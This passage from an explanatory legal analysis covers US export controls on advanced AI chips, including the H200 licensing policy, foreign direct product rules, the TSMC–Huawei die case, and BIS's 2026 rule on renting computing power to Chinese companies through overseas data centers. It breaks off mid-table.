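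Models with publicly available weights were exempt, and so were closed models trained with less computation than it would take to match the best public one. The second exemption would have covered more closed models as public models improved. This avoided requiring a license for a model less capable than one anyone could download.

On May 13, 2025, two days before the main compliance date, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Covington reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce it. BIS removed the country tiers, the allocations and 4E091 in the November 2026 rule, so it no longer has a control written specifically for model weights.

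### Shipping under a License Exception

Two License Exceptions, Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), cover the chips in 3A090.b as well as 3A090.a chips that aren't for data centers, such as the RTX 4090.

Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024) explains how the NAC and ACA license exceptions differ. NAC is for exports to Macau and the D:5 countries, and to companies elsewhere that are headquartered in a D:5 country. The exporter must notify BIS and wait 25 days for BIS to say whether it may use the exception. ACA is for exports to countries in D:1 and D:4 that aren't also in D:5, and it requires no notice. For both exceptions, the exporter needs a written purchase order.

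A seller could send an RTX 4090 to Vietnam under license exception ACA as soon as it had the order, if the buyer was not headquartered in a D:5 country. To send one to China, the seller would first have to notify BIS under license exception NAC, and BIS could refuse. Neither exception is available for an H100.

Mondaq describes the rules as they stood in 2024. NAC and ACA appear to remain in effect, since A&O Shearman does not list them among the exceptions removed in November 2026. However, ACA may not be available for the five new countries, because National Law Review reports that most exceptions are unavailable there.

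License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which helps companies send controlled items abroad for production, remains available in some circumstances. BIS created it in the AI Diffusion Rule and chose to keep it. The exception matters in Malaysia, where companies package chips and assemble servers for customers around the world.

### How BIS decides on applications

BIS publishes how it will review each kind of application. Under a presumption of approval, it expects to grant the license unless it finds a problem with the transaction. Under a presumption of denial, it expects to refuse unless the applicant persuades it otherwise. In a case-by-case review, BIS judges the particular transaction without presuming either outcome.

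Under a presumption of approval or denial, BIS can still decide an application the other way.

| Destination or recipient | When an exporter needs a license | How BIS reviews applications |
|---|---|---|
| China and Macau, for chips that qualify under the January 2026 policy | Always | Case by case |
| China and Macau, for other chips | Unless an exception applies | Presumption of denial |
| Other D:5 countries | Unless an exception applies | Presumption of denial |
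| D:5-headquartered companies in other countries | Unless an exception applies | Presumption of denial |
| D:1 and D:4 countries outside D:5 | Unless an exception applies | Presumption of approval |
| United Arab Emirates | Unless all recipients are on the approved list | Presumption of approval |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Unless the recipient has a US headquarters or parent, or an exception applies | Case by case |

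The table covers processors and the servers that contain them. For high-bandwidth memory sold separately, the June 2026 eCFR text was more generous to foreign companies in China. BIS reviewed license applications for shipments to a factory in China with a presumption of approval if the company that owned the factory had its headquarters outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and with a presumption of denial otherwise.

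An exporter to Malaysia now faces a less favorable starting point than an exporter to Saudi Arabia did under the 2023 policy, even though exports to Malaysia needed no destination-based license before November. For the five countries, BIS considers the effect on US national security and foreign policy. According to National Law Review, it also considers how well the country's export controls work and how closely its government cooperates with BIS on enforcement. An exporter has little control over the last two factors.

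### The H20 decisions

In April 2025, BIS told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. BIS did this without changing 3A090, by using its power to tell a company directly that a particular export needs a license. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory speed or the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips.

The restriction lasted about three months. In July 2025, Nvidia announced that the US government had assured the company it would grant the licenses. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed chips.

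The 15% payment was legally doubtful. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act bars the government from charging a fee in connection with a license application. A company that needs a license is in a weak position to refuse the payment, even if officials call it voluntary.

Licenses for Nvidia's H20 chip didn't lead to many sales. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it, and Nvidia reported only about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025.

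### The H200 policy, condition by condition

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved customers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security put the policy into the regulations on January 15, 2026, and wrote that it was acting to secure the national security benefits of US leadership in AI.

**Performance.** The policy limits chips to 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The H200 is well within these limits, with a bandwidth of 4,800. AMD's MI325X, BIS's other example, is only just within them, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000. Nvidia's newer B200 far exceeds the TPP limit. A chip must also have been on sale in the United States already.

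**US supply.** The applicant must certify that there are enough of the chips in the United States and that exports won't delay any American customer's order. It must also certify that making chips for China won't take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users. The promise about capacity is harder to check, because a chip designer doesn't control how a foundry such as TSMC divides its production among its customers.

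**Volume.** Total shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia has shipped 200,000 H200s to American customers, it can ship up to 100,000 to China and Macau. The cap is calculated separately for each product, so it stops rising for an older chip once Americans stop buying it. The applicant has to tell BIS how many units it has shipped.

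**Testing.** The independent laboratory that confirms the chip's specifications must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial interest in any party to the deal. It can test a sample from each batch rather than every chip, as long as it chooses the sample itself. The test can show that a shipment contains the chips the exporter described, but not where they go afterward.

**End use and customer screening.** The chips can't be for military purposes or for anyone BIS prohibits. The buyer must check its own customers and prevent unauthorized people from using the chips remotely. The application must describe these checks and the buyer's physical security. It must also list remote users who are in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, Belarus, Cuba, North Korea or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there.

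This last group of conditions relies heavily on the buyer. BIS says it will routinely check relevant parts of the certifications, but a Chinese data center is outside the United States, and most of the evidence about its customers will come from the data center itself. BIS can verify the volume cap and the performance limits more easily because they depend mainly on information in the United States.

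**The 25% charge.** BIS's list of conditions doesn't include a payment, but Loveless's *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China* describes a "25% U.S. cut." The government appears to collect it through a tariff. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the United States raised tariffs on chips with the same performance thresholds at the same time. Foundries in Taiwan make these processors, and the new policy requires testing in the United States before export, so the chips have to enter the country first and the government can charge an import tariff on them. Because the charge is formally on an import, it avoids the most obvious constitutional objection to the H20 deal.

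Even if an applicant meets every condition, BIS reviews the application case by case and can still refuse the license. The policy covers only exports from the United States to end users in China or Macau, so BIS presumes it will deny an application to ship the same chip to China from a warehouse in Singapore.

Oddly, a Chinese cloud company can get a case-by-case review for H200s in Beijing but faces a presumption of denial for H200s in its subsidiary's data center in Malaysia. The January text explicitly excludes Chinese-headquartered companies outside China from the easier review. A&O Shearman's summary of the November rule suggests that the easier review also covers them, but National Law Review's account of the same rule mentions no change.

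BIS expected the policy to bring in about 100 additional license applications a year. It is much harder to say how many chips BIS has licensed or how many have reached China. The 2018 Act keeps information in license applications confidential, so most public figures come from the companies. In February 2026, Nvidia told investors that the US government had approved small amounts of H200s for customers in China, but that the company had earned no revenue from them and didn't know whether China would let them in. The total since then is unclear. As with the H20, a sale in practice needs China's permission as well as a BIS license.

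### The suspended Affiliates Rule

An exporter must also check the recipient against the Entity List, and BIS has changed its position on whether a listing covers a company's subsidiaries. Traditionally, a listing applied only to the named company and not to legally separate subsidiaries, although a subsidiary's connection to a listed parent was a reason for caution. A listed company could therefore keep buying American goods through an existing subsidiary or a new one.

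BIS closed this gap with the Affiliates Rule on September 30, 2025. The rule extended the license requirements to any foreign company in which listed parties hold a combined stake of 50% or more, directly or indirectly. If one listed company owns 30% of a supplier and another owns 25%, the supplier is covered because their combined stake is 55%.

The rule made screening much harder because exporters could no longer rely on searching for a customer's name. They had to find out who owned the customer, directly or indirectly. If an exporter knew that a listed party held a stake but couldn't determine how large it was, the exporter had to resolve the question or get a license.

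After a trade truce with China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the rule from November 10, 2025 to November 9, 2026. That end date has passed, so the rule is back in force unless BIS extended the suspension.

The Affiliates Rule often makes no difference for the most powerful AI chips, because a Chinese company's majority-owned subsidiary generally needs a license anyway if its parent is headquartered in China. The rule matters more for products outside 3A090 and 4A090, such as the ordinary servers and networking equipment that a Chinese AI company also needs to build a data center. It also matters for joint ventures in which listed companies own half the shares but the ultimate parent, if there is one, is elsewhere.

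### Bills on chip sales

BIS made all of these changes by regulation or guidance, and a later administration could reverse them in the same way. Some members of Congress want to put limits on chip sales into law.

The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to give American buyers priority before selling advanced chips to China and other countries of concern. The Senate included it in its version of the defense bill for fiscal year 2026, but Congress left it out of the final version in December 2025. A month later, BIS adopted a similar idea in its H200 policy by setting conditions on US supply. BIS can drop those conditions without a vote in Congress.

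Another bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with major arms sales. The executive branch would no longer decide alone whether to license the H200. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in January 2026.

A third bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS clearer authority over access to chips through the cloud. WilmerHale noted in November 2026 that the bill had not become law. Bills that haven't passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. They could still pass before then as part of the annual defense bill, since Congress usually passes it in December and often adds export-control provisions to it.

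## How do US rules reach chips made abroad?

Nvidia designs its processors in the United States, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of them in Taiwan. TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. Another Taiwanese company may build the chips into a rack and ship it straight to Malaysia. The chips then never enter the United States, yet they are still subject to the EAR.

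BIS claims jurisdiction over foreign-made goods in two main ways. Its foreign direct product rules cover goods based on the technology and equipment used to make them, while the de minimis rule covers goods based on the value of their American content.

### The direct product rule for AI chips

Holland & Knight (2024) explains that every foreign direct product rule has two parts. One specifies the products and how they are made, and the other specifies a destination, an end use or an end user. The rule applies only if an item meets both parts. The version for AI chips is § 734.9(h), which a seller can use to check whether the rule covers, for example, an H100 made by TSMC.

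The seller first checks what the item is. The rule covers items in 3A090 and 4A090, their ".z" counterparts and some related technology, so it covers an H100 but not an ordinary laptop processor.

The seller then looks at how the manufacturer made the chip. The H100 meets this part of the test if it is the "direct product" of certain US technology or software. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* quotes the definition, which covers anything "produced directly by the use of technology or software." The H100 also meets this part if even one essential machine in the plant that made it is itself the direct product of US technology or software. TSMC's production lines include etching and inspection machines from American companies.

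This part of the test excludes very few advanced chips. In its January 2025 rule for foundries, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that exceeding the control thresholds is "extremely challenging" without US technology, software and tools.

Finally, the seller checks where the chip is going. In October 2022 the rule covered chips bound for China. BIS later added more countries, and in January 2025 it extended the rule worldwide. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope in November 2026 while removing most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

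An H100 shipped from Taiwan to Germany is therefore subject to the EAR, although it doesn't need a license for that destination. If the German data center later rents its chips to a developer in Beijing, BIS can require authorization only because the chips are still subject to the EAR. According to National Law Review, a chip also stays subject to the EAR after a foreign company builds it into a board or server.

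### The de minimis rule

Under the older de minimis rule, a foreign-made product is generally outside the EAR if controlled US-origin content makes up 25% or less of its value, according to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. The limit is 10% for a few destinations, such as Iran. "Controlled" content means parts that would need a license if shipped to the same destination on their own.

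Suppose a South Korean company sells a $200,000 machine containing $40,000 of controlled American parts. The American share is 20%, so under the rule the machine is subject to the EAR if it goes to Iran but not if it goes to Vietnam.

A seller has to pass both tests. A chip from TSMC may contain no American parts and still be subject to US rules because it is a direct product of American technology.

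BIS has also removed the 25% de minimis allowance for some products. Certain chipmaking machines are subject to the EAR if they contain even one US-origin chip of a listed type and are going to Macau or a D:5 country. Morrison Foerster reports that, under the new data-center control in § 744.24, a reseller who knows of a forbidden use can't rely on the de minimis rule for American chips inside a foreign server.

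### The stricter versions for listed companies

Some companies on the Entity List face broader direct product rules, which BIS marks with a footnote beside the company's name. Footnote 1 covers Huawei, the Chinese telecom and chip company, and its affiliates. Footnote 4 covers organizations involved in supercomputing and advanced chips, including 28 that BIS restricted in 2022 and 13 that it added in 2023. Footnote 5, which BIS created in December 2024, covers 16 Chinese organizations and mainly restricts chipmaking equipment.

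The rules for footnotes 1 and 4 aren't limited to AI chips. A phone processor is far below the limits in 3A090, but TSMC needs a license to make one for Huawei if American technology or equipment is involved. The rules apply when a listed company is a party to the sale, for example as the buyer or end user, or when the product will go into something the company makes, buys or orders.

These versions depend on the seller's knowledge that a listed company is involved, which leaves a gap if the company orders through someone else.

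### How TSMC came to make dies for Huawei

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of the footnote 1 rule. In October 2024, the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B AI processor and found a TSMC die inside.

TSMC reported the discovery to the US government. It also stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with the bitcoin-mining equipment maker Bitmain, because a chip it had made for Sophgo matched the one in Huawei's processor. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

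In March 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cited government officials as saying that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies and that Huawei had all of them.

TSMC could have needed a license for either of two reasons. The first is the chip and its destination. The 910B reportedly performs about 320 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 5,120, just over the 4,800 limit. TSMC makes the dies with American equipment, and Sophgo is in China. Those facts would be enough to require a license for dies shipped after the present thresholds took effect in November 2023, even if TSMC believed everything Sophgo told it.

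The second reason is that Huawei is on the Entity List. That listing's restrictions apply whatever the chip's performance, so they could also cover earlier shipments, but BIS would have to show that TSMC knew the dies were for Huawei or consciously ignored the signs. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

The case also showed that a foundry may know little about what a chip will do, even though it knows exactly how the chip is made. In January 2025, BIS wrote that contracts can bar foundries from analyzing a customer's design files, and that a chip's performance is hard to judge from those files. A customer can also have another company package the foundry's dies into a more powerful product.

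In 2023, BIS told foundries that more than 50 billion transistors in a product with high-bandwidth memory was a warning sign. It later concluded that a chip with fewer transistors could still exceed the limits in 3A090. Huawei's die may be an example. Its reported area is about 666 square millimeters, so it would have roughly 44 billion transistors if it had the same transistor density as Nvidia's A100, which TSMC makes with similar technology.

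### What a foundry must now presume

Since BIS's January 2025 rule, a foundry or packaging company must presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a and is for data centers unless it can show otherwise. Packaging companies connect finished dies, put them in a protective case and test them. "Advanced" includes any logic chip made with "16/14 nanometer" technology or better. That technology is about ten years old, and manufacturers use it for phones, televisions and cars as well as AI chips.

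ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* describes three ways to overcome the presumption:

- A designer that BIS treats as "approved" or "authorized" supplies a data sheet or other statement that the chip is below the limits in 3A090.a.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
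- A packaging company on BIS's approved list makes the same kind of attestation about the transistor count.

For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the January 2025 text raises the transistor limit to 35 billion in 2027 and later to 40 billion.

BIS chose these measures because companies can check them. A foundry knows which manufacturing technology it used, and it can work out the transistor count with the packaging company. Neither measures computing power directly, so the presumption also covers many chips unrelated to AI.

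At the same time, as part of the fallout from the Huawei case, BIS added 16 companies, including Sophgo, to the Entity List. Fourteen were in China and two were in Singapore.

### Approved and authorized designers

BIS lists approved designers by name in Supplement No. 6 to Part 740. Nvidia, AMD and Apple were on the original list. Other companies can apply, and a committee of several US agencies decides.

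Authorized status is a temporary alternative that depends mainly on where a company is headquartered. Holland & Knight reports that only designers headquartered in Taiwan or a country in Group A:1 or A:5, which consist mostly of US allies and partners, can qualify. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) explains that foundries dealing with authorized designers have extra duties to vet them and report to BIS.

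Designers in the favored places must apply for approved status to stay authorized. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline from April 13 to December 31, 2026. After that date, applicants may count as authorized for 180 days. If a Japanese startup misses the deadline, the presumption could apply to its chips again, although its foundry could still use the transistor count to overcome it.

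### The November 2026 changes

On November 19, 2026, BIS removed the two transistor-count routes for designers in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It also removed them for designers elsewhere whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these countries. These designers now generally need approved or authorized status, even for a chip with few transistors.

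BIS also added a provision to § 744.23 that requires a license for an applicable 3A090.a chip to any destination if its designer has neither status. BIS had designed the presumption to work with the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement, so the presumption had less effect once that requirement was gone. The new provision partly made up for this.

The change is meant to stop Chinese companies from ordering their own chips through companies in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes foreign foundries as one of three routes to computing power for Chinese companies, along with smuggled chips and rented ones. The Sophgo case doesn't fully explain the change, since Sophgo was openly Chinese, but in 2025 BIS had already reported persistent evasion through intermediaries and shell companies.

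Israeli chip designers are among those most affected. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for any that BIS hasn't already approved, because Israel is in neither Country Group A:1 nor A:5. A company can ship an H100 to Israel without a destination-based license, because Israel is in Group A:6, which exempts it from the requirement for D:4 countries. But TSMC may need a license to supply an Israeli startup with a much weaker chip that the startup designed itself. An Emirati designer appears to be better placed, because the United Arab Emirates is now in A:5.

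Foundries reportedly reacted quickly. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC paused several shipments, for both Chinese and non-Chinese designers, while it checked their compliance. TSMC hasn't confirmed this. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, notes that foundries can no longer simply rely on the specifications a customer gives them.

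It's less clear how many consumer chips the change affects. Nikkei's unnamed source said it covers phone processors and self-driving chips. But according to The Vanguard USA's account of the regulatory text, the presumption applies only to chips that also meet certain transistor-count criteria, which could exclude smaller ones.

The South Korean trade newspaper *Electronic Times* (2026) reported concern about the effect on Samsung's foundry business and on Korean packaging companies, which had used the approved-packager route to quickly handle orders from designers in third countries.

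### The guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips

BIS has also used the direct product rule against chips that Chinese companies design. On May 13, 2025, it announced guidance on three Huawei processors, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. BIS initially said that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violates US export controls, but soon revised the announcement to warn of the "risks" of using them instead.

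The law firm Crowell & Moring explains the legal theory. It doesn't depend on where the user is or whether the user has any American connection, and it has several steps:

1. The chips meet the limits in 3A090, and it is highly probable that someone used US technology, software or machinery to make them.
2. They are therefore likely to be subject to the EAR, even if a foundry in China made them.
3. Someone needed a BIS license to produce them or deliver them to Huawei, and BIS presumes that nobody had one.
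4. General Prohibition 10, the rule that stops a technician from servicing a smuggled server, then bars anyone who knows of that violation from dealing in the chips.

BIS applies this prohibition throughout the chip's life, so selling, financing, repairing or using an Ascend could each be a new violation. License Exceptions don't cover these activities, which need separate authorization. But BIS said it didn't intend to act against companies that obtain such a chip only to analyze it, as TechInsights had done.

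BIS applies the same presumption to chips other than these three models if they meet 3A090's limits and the company that developed or made them, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.

The theory is strongest for the dies from TSMC, because their origin is well documented. For chips made in China, it depends more on inferring what equipment the foundry used, although SMIC, China's most advanced foundry, is known to have bought American machines. A user can try to rebut the presumption, but would need production evidence that only Huawei and its suppliers are likely to have.

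The knowledge requirement matters most for an ordinary user. A company that bought an Ascend server hasn't violated General Prohibition 10 if it knew nothing of the earlier violation. By publishing the guidance, BIS made it much harder for a company to argue that it didn't know. It's still debatable whether a public presumption about a whole product line proves that a particular user knew of a violation involving a particular chip.

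### Foreign objections

China's Commerce Ministry called the Ascend guidance unilateral bullying, and the change of wording didn't satisfy the ministry. It warned that anyone who carries out or helps carry out the US measures may violate China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. A multinational company that removes Ascend chips to satisfy BIS could therefore face legal trouble in China.

The guidance also put pressure on countries that wanted to buy chips from both the US and China. A week after BIS published it, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project using Huawei's Ascend chips. The government withdrew the statement within about a day.

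The broader objection is that these rules exceed US jurisdiction. Countries normally regulate conduct on their own territory and by their own citizens and companies. When a Taiwanese foundry sells a chip to a Chinese designer, the only American connection may be a machine in the factory. European governments objected to a similar claim of jurisdiction in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from using American technology to make equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community called the measures contrary to international law, and Britain and France ordered companies to honor their contracts. Reagan lifted the restrictions that November.

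The usual defense is that foreign companies accept conditions when they buy American technology. This is fairly convincing for a machine sold today, but weaker for one that a foundry bought before October 2022, when there was no such condition on AI chips.

BIS's December 2024 rules on chipmaking equipment exempted exports from Japan, the Netherlands and other countries that it expected to apply similar controls. Companies elsewhere would face some pressure to comply even if BIS were wrong about its jurisdiction. Crowell & Moring points out that BIS can add a foreign company to the Entity List for acting against US interests even if the company has broken no US law, and a foundry that lost access to American machines and spare parts would struggle to keep operating.

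Other governments can also apply export controls to products made abroad. In October 2025, China announced license requirements for some foreign-made products containing Chinese rare earths worth as little as 0.1% of the product's value, and for some made with Chinese rare-earth technology. It suspended the requirements for a year that November, after the trade truce with the United States.

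## Is renting out computing power an export?

A developer in Beijing can use an H100 in Malaysia without receiving it. The developer sends data and instructions over the internet, the chip processes them, and the results come back. For years, BIS held that the company renting out the chip had not exported anything.

Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the position that renting out computing power is not an export to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. In a passage WilmerHale quotes, BIS reasoned that a provider of computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user." BIS took a similar view of software on American servers, which foreign customers could use remotely without causing an export as long as they couldn't download it and received no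 code, license key or controlled technology.

The Remote Access Rule requires a license to send chips to a data center, or to change how a data center uses them, if that data center rents enough computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The rule doesn't classify the renting itself as an export. Legal 500 describes this as a narrowing of the old position, not a complete reversal.

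### The overseas rental market

The older advice became much more important once Chinese companies could no longer buy the best chips. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced American AI chips, according to National Law Review, as companies built data centers there to supply computing power to China. Some of the chips probably went to China illegally, but there was less reason to smuggle them when renting computing power appeared to be legal.

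Renting out computing power seemed even safer legally after BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* concluded that, once the rescission was official, no US export control would restrict a company's use of lawfully obtained chips to serve AI developers in China. BIS did warn that month that a seller might need a license if it knew that a data center would be used to train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, but most commercial rentals were well outside that warning.

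BIS (2026) said the new rule aims to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the existing restrictions. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reports that BIS called the rule a logical extension of its earlier controls. BIS said it was concerned about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and shifts in the military balance.

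### What section 744.24 requires

Under § 744.24, a seller needs a license if it knows, at the time of the transaction, that the items are going to a data center that supplies, or is going to supply, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of computing power to companies based in D:5 countries, or for them. The data center can be in any foreign country. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries whose companies the rule restricts as customers.

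The control applies to processors in 3A090.a and 3A090.b, the servers in 4A090, the related ".z" items, and associated software and technology. Nvidia's H20 is outside 3A090, so a data center could install any number of H20s for Chinese customers without triggering this requirement.

No License Exceptions are available unless BIS provides otherwise, and BIS reviews applications case by case.

### The threshold in hardware

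Aggregate TPP is the sum of the individual chips' TPPs. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 757 of them come to just under 12 million, and the 758th takes the total over the line. National Law Review made the same calculation for other products:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
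| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 rack | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Each of these racks holds 72 chips, either B200s or B300s, connected so they can work as a single machine. Five racks are a small part of a modern AI data center.

WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, more than twice the new threshold. But that allowance counted chips shipped to a buyer. The new threshold counts only computing power that a data center makes available to covered companies, so an operator with 100,000 H100s and no such customers has nothing to count toward it.

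The limit is still high enough for serious AI work. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s had an aggregate TPP of about 32 million, nearly three times the threshold. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, which takes roughly two months on that cluster. On 757 chips of the same speed, training would take about five months. Because TPP measures speed rather than total work, a company can rent 757 H100s for years and stay below the threshold, but renting 800 for even an afternoon would exceed it.

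### Linked sites and several customers

BIS adds up the access that covered companies receive across "linked data centers," so an operator can't avoid the threshold just by dividing a customer's chips between buildings. Data centers are linked if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, even if their only connection is digital.

Suppose an operator rents a Chinese company 400 H100s in Malaysia and another 400 in Thailand. Each site provides about 6.3 million TPP. The control applies if the operator runs them as one pool, because the total is 12.7 million, but neither site reaches the threshold if the two are truly separate. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to customers headquartered in D:5 countries from the rest.

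It's less clear whether to count several unrelated Chinese customers together. National Law Review quotes wording that refers to "companies," which suggests that two customers with 400 chips each would add up to 800. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the threshold as computing provided to "a" company, which would let an operator serve many such customers if each stayed below the limit. The first reading is safer for an operator, since BIS is concerned with data centers that provide large amounts of computing to these companies as a group.

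### Who the computing is for

The control applies when a data center rents chips directly to an AI developer from Shenzhen. It also applies if the developer rents them through a reseller, because the computing is still "for" the developer.

Holland & Knight quotes a broader example from BIS's explanation of the rule. The data center's customer may have no connection to a D:5 country, but it trains AI models for a D:5-headquartered company, takes part in training them, or provides models to one. (BIS calls these "super intelligence" models. It evidently means AI in general, since it uses the same term for systems that recommend products to shoppers.)

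Say a Singaporean software firm rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to train a model under contract for a bank in Shanghai. A seller who knows of the arrangement needs a license to supply those chips. The rule is harder to apply if the firm trains a model for its own business and later sells access to fifty customers, one of them in Shanghai. BIS's wording about "providing" models seems to cover the sale, but it's unclear whether all 1,000 chips count toward the threshold or only the few that serve the Shanghai customer. It's also unclear whether publishing a model's weights for anyone to download counts as providing the model to Chinese companies.

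The license requirement depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, but BIS also expects data centers to check whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be reading "ultimate parent" broadly enough to include control as well as ownership. Greenberg Traurig explains that the checks are meant to stop companies from using restructurings or spinoffs to avoid the rule, for example by moving an AI division to Singapore on paper. A 20% Chinese stake in a customer doesn't by itself require a license under the operative wording, but a seller that learns of one has a reason to ask who makes the customer's decisions.

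### What a seller has to find out

Section 744.24 uses the EAR's ordinary definition of knowledge, but BIS is much more demanding than usual about how a seller shows that it didn't know. It expects the seller to obtain information about how the data center checks its own customers, and to be able to produce that information.

The National Law Review describes this as due diligence "two layers deep," because the seller has to check both its customer and its customer's customers. If one of those customers trains models for other companies, those companies are a third layer.

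If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller has knowledge unless the seller resolves the problem before shipping. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) also lists both inability and refusal, so the warning sign remains even if the data center has a good reason for not providing the information. If the Malaysian operator has promised its customers confidentiality, the Texas company must find the information another way, obtain a license or give up the sale.

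The presumption doesn't make a seller responsible for every false statement an operator makes. If the operator supplied detailed, plausible records that turned out to be false, and nothing else was suspicious, the seller would have a good argument that it lacked knowledge under § 744.24. Its argument would be much weaker if it had accepted a one-line assurance that the data center had no Chinese customers.

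### After the chips are installed

BIS treats a switch to a restricted use as a transfer. An operator, or anyone else in possession of the chips, can therefore need a license to make that switch long after the sale, even if they took no part in the original shipment.

Section 744.24(e) requires sellers to include a notice with certain shipments made without a license, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). The notice must tell the recipient that using the items later for restricted computing would need BIS's authorization. According to National Law Review, it must also tell the recipient to follow BIS's guidance on checking customers.

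If BIS sees an unacceptable risk, it can also tell a company directly that a license is required, as it did with Nvidia for the H20. The company then can't rely on its own view of the facts.

### The deadline for existing services

Some data centers were already renting large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in D:5 countries when BIS published the rule. To continue, they must obtain a license by February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date. Those that don't may "face future export restrictions."

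An operator must have the license by then, not just have applied for it. BIS's general rules allow up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, so even an operator that applied on the first day might not get an answer until the deadline.

It's also unclear exactly what the license would permit, since the operator already has the chips and may not be changing how it uses them. WilmerHale points out that BIS doesn't identify the prohibition that the license would lift, or define the "significant" computing power that makes the deadline apply. BIS appears to mean more than 12 million TPP. Unusually, BIS threatens future restrictions instead of stating that continuing the service is a violation. An operator that depends on American chips would probably take the threat seriously anyway, because losing access to new ones could put it out of business.

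### The exception for recommender systems

Section 744.24 doesn't apply to computing that a data center provides only for "commercial recommender systems," as long as the required report is filed with BIS. These systems rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. One example is the software that chooses the next video on a social media app.

The exception covers only systems designed and used exclusively for recommendations. It excludes any system that generates new text, images, video, software or other content, even if the system also makes recommendations. A Chinese shopping company could use the exception for software that sorts products by a customer's past purchases, but not for a chatbot that discusses the products and then suggests one.

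BIS will find it hard to tell from outside what rented chips are being used for. The same H100s can rank videos or train a language model, and the contract may look the same in both cases. An operator that relies on the exception would need some way to know which programs its customer runs, and many cloud customers would resist that.

### The older control on a data center's main customer

BIS also says that the 2023 headquarters requirement, in § 744.23(a)(3), already restricted some of these rentals. The requirement covers exports of AI chips "for an entity" that is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is. Holland & Knight quotes BIS as saying that "for an entity" includes a company that is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data center's computing capacity. BIS uses "primary" to mean more than 50% of the total.

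This test looks at a customer's share of the data center, while § 744.24 looks at the amount of computing. Here is how they apply to four data centers that each rent to one Chinese company, assuming the seller knows about the arrangement:

| H100s in the data center | H100s the Chinese company rents | Share | TPP rented | Older control | § 744.24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 150 | 75% | 2.4 million | Applies | Does not apply |
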